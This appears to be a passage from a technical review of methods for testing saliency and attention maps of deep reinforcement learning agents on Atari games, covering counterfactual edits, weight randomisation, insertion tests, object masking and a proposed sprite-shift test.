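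They then tested three claims of their own in Breakout and Amidar, a maze game like Ms. Pac-Man. For agents with DQN's encoder, they made gradient maps, blur maps and maps from masking whole objects, none of which involves stretching an attention grid. They edited the state of the game rather than its pixels, using ToyBox, a rebuilt set of Atari games whose contents a researcher can set. The game could therefore really produce the resulting pictures.

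The first claim was that the Breakout agent aims at tunnels through the bricks, based on a bright patch at a tunnel in its saliency map. If the claim were right, the patch should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. But the patch became weaker when the bricks moved left and stronger when they moved right. Mirroring the whole scene, including the ball and paddle, didn't preserve the pattern either. The brightness depended heavily on the tunnel's position, so the agent had not learned a general rule about tunnels.

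The second claim was that the Amidar agent uses the displayed score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it or made it count down from 3,000. All four changes lowered the agent's reward, by different amounts, but the brightness of the score in the saliency maps hardly changed. For the object-based maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness ranged from 0.04 to 0.27.

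The third claim was that the agent watches enemies more closely as they approach. When the researchers moved enemies nearer or further away, the correlation between distance and brightness on the object-based maps stayed between −0.06 and 0.04.

The experiments supported none of the three explanations as stated. The maps correctly indicated that the score mattered in Amidar, since changing it hurt the agent's play, but they didn't show how it mattered or which changes would hurt play most. The claim about enemies was wrong, although it had looked convincing to people watching the game.

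*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports a more successful test, perhaps because its claim is more modest. Beylier, Selder and colleagues trained Breakout agents with four learning algorithms and identical networks. The bricks ended up with about 60% of the relevance in DQN and its variant QR-DQN, and about 20% in A2C and PPO. When the bricks were recoloured, DQN and QR-DQN lost nearly all their reward during training, while A2C and PPO were almost unaffected. Recolouring the score and a wall had no measurable effect on any of the four.

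The maps had correctly shown which agents would fail. Since the networks had the same design, the encoder's geometry can't explain the difference. But this tests whole objects, so a map drawn several pixels off could still pass if most of the brightness fell on the bricks.

### Randomising the weights

A map that explains a trained agent should change when the agent loses what it has learned. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, tested five methods this way on DQN agents in four games. They randomized the network's weights layer by layer, from the output backwards, and compared each new map with the original over 1,000 states per game.

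Most of the maps changed a great deal, but those from the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues depended little on the output layer, which turns features into a choice. Covering spots with black instead of blurring them made no real difference. Measuring only the chosen action, instead of all actions, made the maps depend much more on the output layer.

A short calculation suggests why. Suppose a blur changes the last hidden layer by a vector Δh. If the output weights are independent random values with mean zero and equal variance, the expected sum of squared output changes is proportional to the squared length of Δh. Any such random output layer therefore gives roughly the same map, which shows where blurring disturbs the hidden layer. A trained output layer would give a similar map if its weight vectors for different actions pointed in varied directions.

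This limits what we can conclude from the earlier comparison, in which Mott and colleagues matched S3TA's attention with blur maps. The match still supports the position of the attention patches, but it is weaker evidence that the patches explain why the agent chose one action over another.

### Uncovering the important pixels first

Huber and colleagues also used an insertion test, which starts with the picture completely covered and uncovers 84 pixels at a time (about 1.2% of the frame), beginning with those the map ranks highest. If the ranking is good, the output for the agent's original action should rise quickly, giving a large area under the curve. They left out the reverse test, deletion, because it resembles the way these maps are made.

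They measured two outputs, the Q-value and the advantage. The Q-value estimates future reward after taking an action, and the advantage is the Q-value minus the state's overall value. The table gives results with a black cover. Occlusion slides a black square over the picture, and SARFA counts only changes specific to the chosen action. "Random" is a map of random numbers.

| Game | Q-value, occlusion | Q-value, blur | Q-value, random | Advantage, SARFA | Advantage, blur | Advantage, random |
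| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 1.70 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Breakout | 3.16 | 3.04 | 2.13 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Frostbite | 5.65 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 1.22 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.13 |

The blur method beat random maps in every row, but often not by much. When the cover was random pixels instead of black, random maps had better advantage scores in Frostbite and Space Invaders than all the methods in the main comparison.

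Some of the high numbers are suspicious. Huber and colleagues divided each Q-value by its value for the complete picture, so every curve ends at 1. An average of 5.65 means the agent gave partly covered pictures much higher Q-values than the complete one. The agent had never seen mostly black frames, so its outputs for them may be a poor guide to its behavior in normal play.

The choice of cover also favours methods that use the same cover. Occlusion with grey squares had the best Q-value results in three games when the cover was random pixels, but did about as well as random maps when the cover was black. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, warns that the results of these tests depend on the size of the altered patches and on what replaces them.

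An insertion test could still be useful for attention maps because, unlike inverting or trimming weights on the grid, it works on pixels, so uncovering the wrong ones should lower the score. A researcher could compare two maps drawn from the same DQN-grid weights, one stretched and one centred on the receptive fields. Both would be tested with the same cover, so the cover shouldn't give either much of an advantage.

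### Masking the picture before the encoder

Another approach is to hide part of the picture permanently and train the agent on what remains, as Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) did for Atari in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*. Their method, OCCAM, keeps the pixels inside a box around each object and blacks out the rest before the encoder receives the frame. A stricter version, the binary mask, fills the boxes with plain white. The researchers trained PPO agents on the normal games for 40 million frames with three seeds, then tested some of them on altered versions.

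| Game | Ordinary frames | Object masks | Binary masks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Pong, "lazy" enemy | −4.4 | 20.0 | 11.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,174 | 5,880 | 4,833 |
| River Raid | 7,849 | 7,939 | 8,077 |
| River Raid, linear river | 6,689 | 2,904 | 2,705 |

Like DeGuV's mask, this one covers pixels and is not displaced. But it shows what the agent could see, which may be more than the agent used. For example, both paddles and the ball are visible in the masked Pong.

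The lazy enemy version, in which the opponent stops moving while the ball travels towards the agent, is more informative. The agent with ordinary frames went from a perfect score to losing, so it must have relied on the opponent's paddle. Blüml and colleagues think masking made agents rely on the ball instead. This is a little doubtful, because Pong has hardly any background to remove and they used only three seeds.

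River Raid shows a limit of any mask. The masked agents couldn't see the river banks, yet they scored as well as the others. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the agents learned the river's course by playing. When the course changed, the object-masked agent lost 63% of its score, while the agent that could see the banks lost 15%. Knowledge of the river was evidently in the network's weights, so no map of the screen could show it.

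*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also hides parts of the screen, in twelve Atari games. In its version of Boxing, only the left half of the ring is visible. The paper is about learning well from another player's recorded games, but the setup would also be a strict test of maps, since any patch highlighted well inside the hidden half would have to be an error.

Masks that a network learns are closer to attention. Krauss and Yairi also trained agents with an inverted version of their mask over encoded features, which kept 84% of the total weight instead of 16%. These agents still did worse in most games and learned almost nothing in Seaquest, so the original masks had picked out features that mattered. In Freeway, the inverted agent did about as well as an unmasked one. This may be partly because the cells overlap, so a neighbouring cell can still contain some of a hidden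 object.

Learned masks over pixels avoid that leak. However, Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* that the network computing the mask reads the whole image, so nobody knows how it will behave on unfamiliar screens. They instead mask the connections between grid cells inside an attention network, which improved results on unseen levels of Procgen. But those cells come from a convolutional encoder, so they are still hard to relate to pixels.

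In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) apply the mask to the pixels of images given to a classifier, filling the hidden areas with noise that matches the image's average brightness and contrast. Accuracy stayed near that of an unmasked classifier on five tasks, so they argue that the visible areas are sufficient for the prediction. This conclusion is reasonable for the classifier, although the mask's outline may itself carry information, as with DeGuV. Nobody seems to have applied the method to Atari agents.

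### Moving one sprite

None of these tests measures how far an attention patch is from the object that caused it. Moving a single sprite, such as one enemy, by known distances would:

1. Choose a frame with the sprite on plain background, away from the edges and from similar objects. Record the attention map and the action probabilities, then remove the sprite and record them again. The difference between the maps isolates the sprite's own patch.
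2. Put the sprite back one pixel further along, and repeat for at least three strides of the encoder. For an agent with a frame stack, move the sprite equally in all four frames, so that its apparent speed stays the same. For an agent with a memory, replay the preceding frames with the sprite moved in those as well.
3. At each position, record the peak of the difference map, the peak of a blur map and the action probabilities.
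4. Plot the attention peak against the sprite's true position and compare the result with the prediction from the encoder's geometry. Repeat for many frames and, if there are several attention heads, for each head.

The prediction assumes that attention goes to the cell whose receptive field is centred nearest the sprite. The table gives the expected shift of the peak, in pixels of the agent's input image, when the sprite starts at the centre of a cell.

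| Sprite moves | DQN encoder, stretched map | DQN encoder, centred patches | Interpretable Feature Extractor | S3TA, horizontally |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 16 | 24 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 24 | 36 | 24 | 24 | 24 |

A stretched DQN map should therefore move one and a half times as far as the sprite, in jumps of 12 pixels. If it does, the displacement is a drawing error and centring the patches will remove it. If a centred patch moves the right distance but stays on one side of the sprite, probably either the attention layer gives more weight to an off-centre cell or a memory has shifted the evidence sideways. Changing the time since the sprite appeared would help distinguish these two causes. A patch that stays put while the sprite moves may be a response to the location itself.

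The attention map can be checked against the blur map. If the blur map's peak follows the sprite and the attention peak doesn't, the agent is using the sprite, and the attention map shows it in the wrong place or not at all. If neither the blur map nor the action probabilities respond to the sprite, an attention patch on the sprite doesn't explain the action, even if the patch is well placed.

The one-pixel steps matter because the sprite's features change as it moves within each 8-pixel stride, and attention may jump early, late or back and forth. *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2021) explains that features shift exactly with the picture only when the convolutions have a stride of one, apart from effects at the edges.

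Similar tests on image classifiers move the whole picture. *Tracking translation invariance in CNNs* (2021) compares a network's outputs over 441 shifts, from −10 to +10 pixels horizontally and vertically. *COSE* (2023) scores saliency maps on whether they move with the image. *HiLRP* (2026) shifts the input of a vision transformer and reports how closely the maps follow, with a rank correlation of about 0.90 for its own maps and 0.41 to 0.61 for a gradient map.

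No one appears to have published the sprite test for an Atari agent's attention map. Atrey and colleagues came closest by shifting Breakout's bricks and moving Amidar's enemies, but they measured how bright the objects were on the map rather than how far its peak moved. Pham and Cangelosi's agent with overlapping windows would be a good first subject, because their version without overlap should pass the test.
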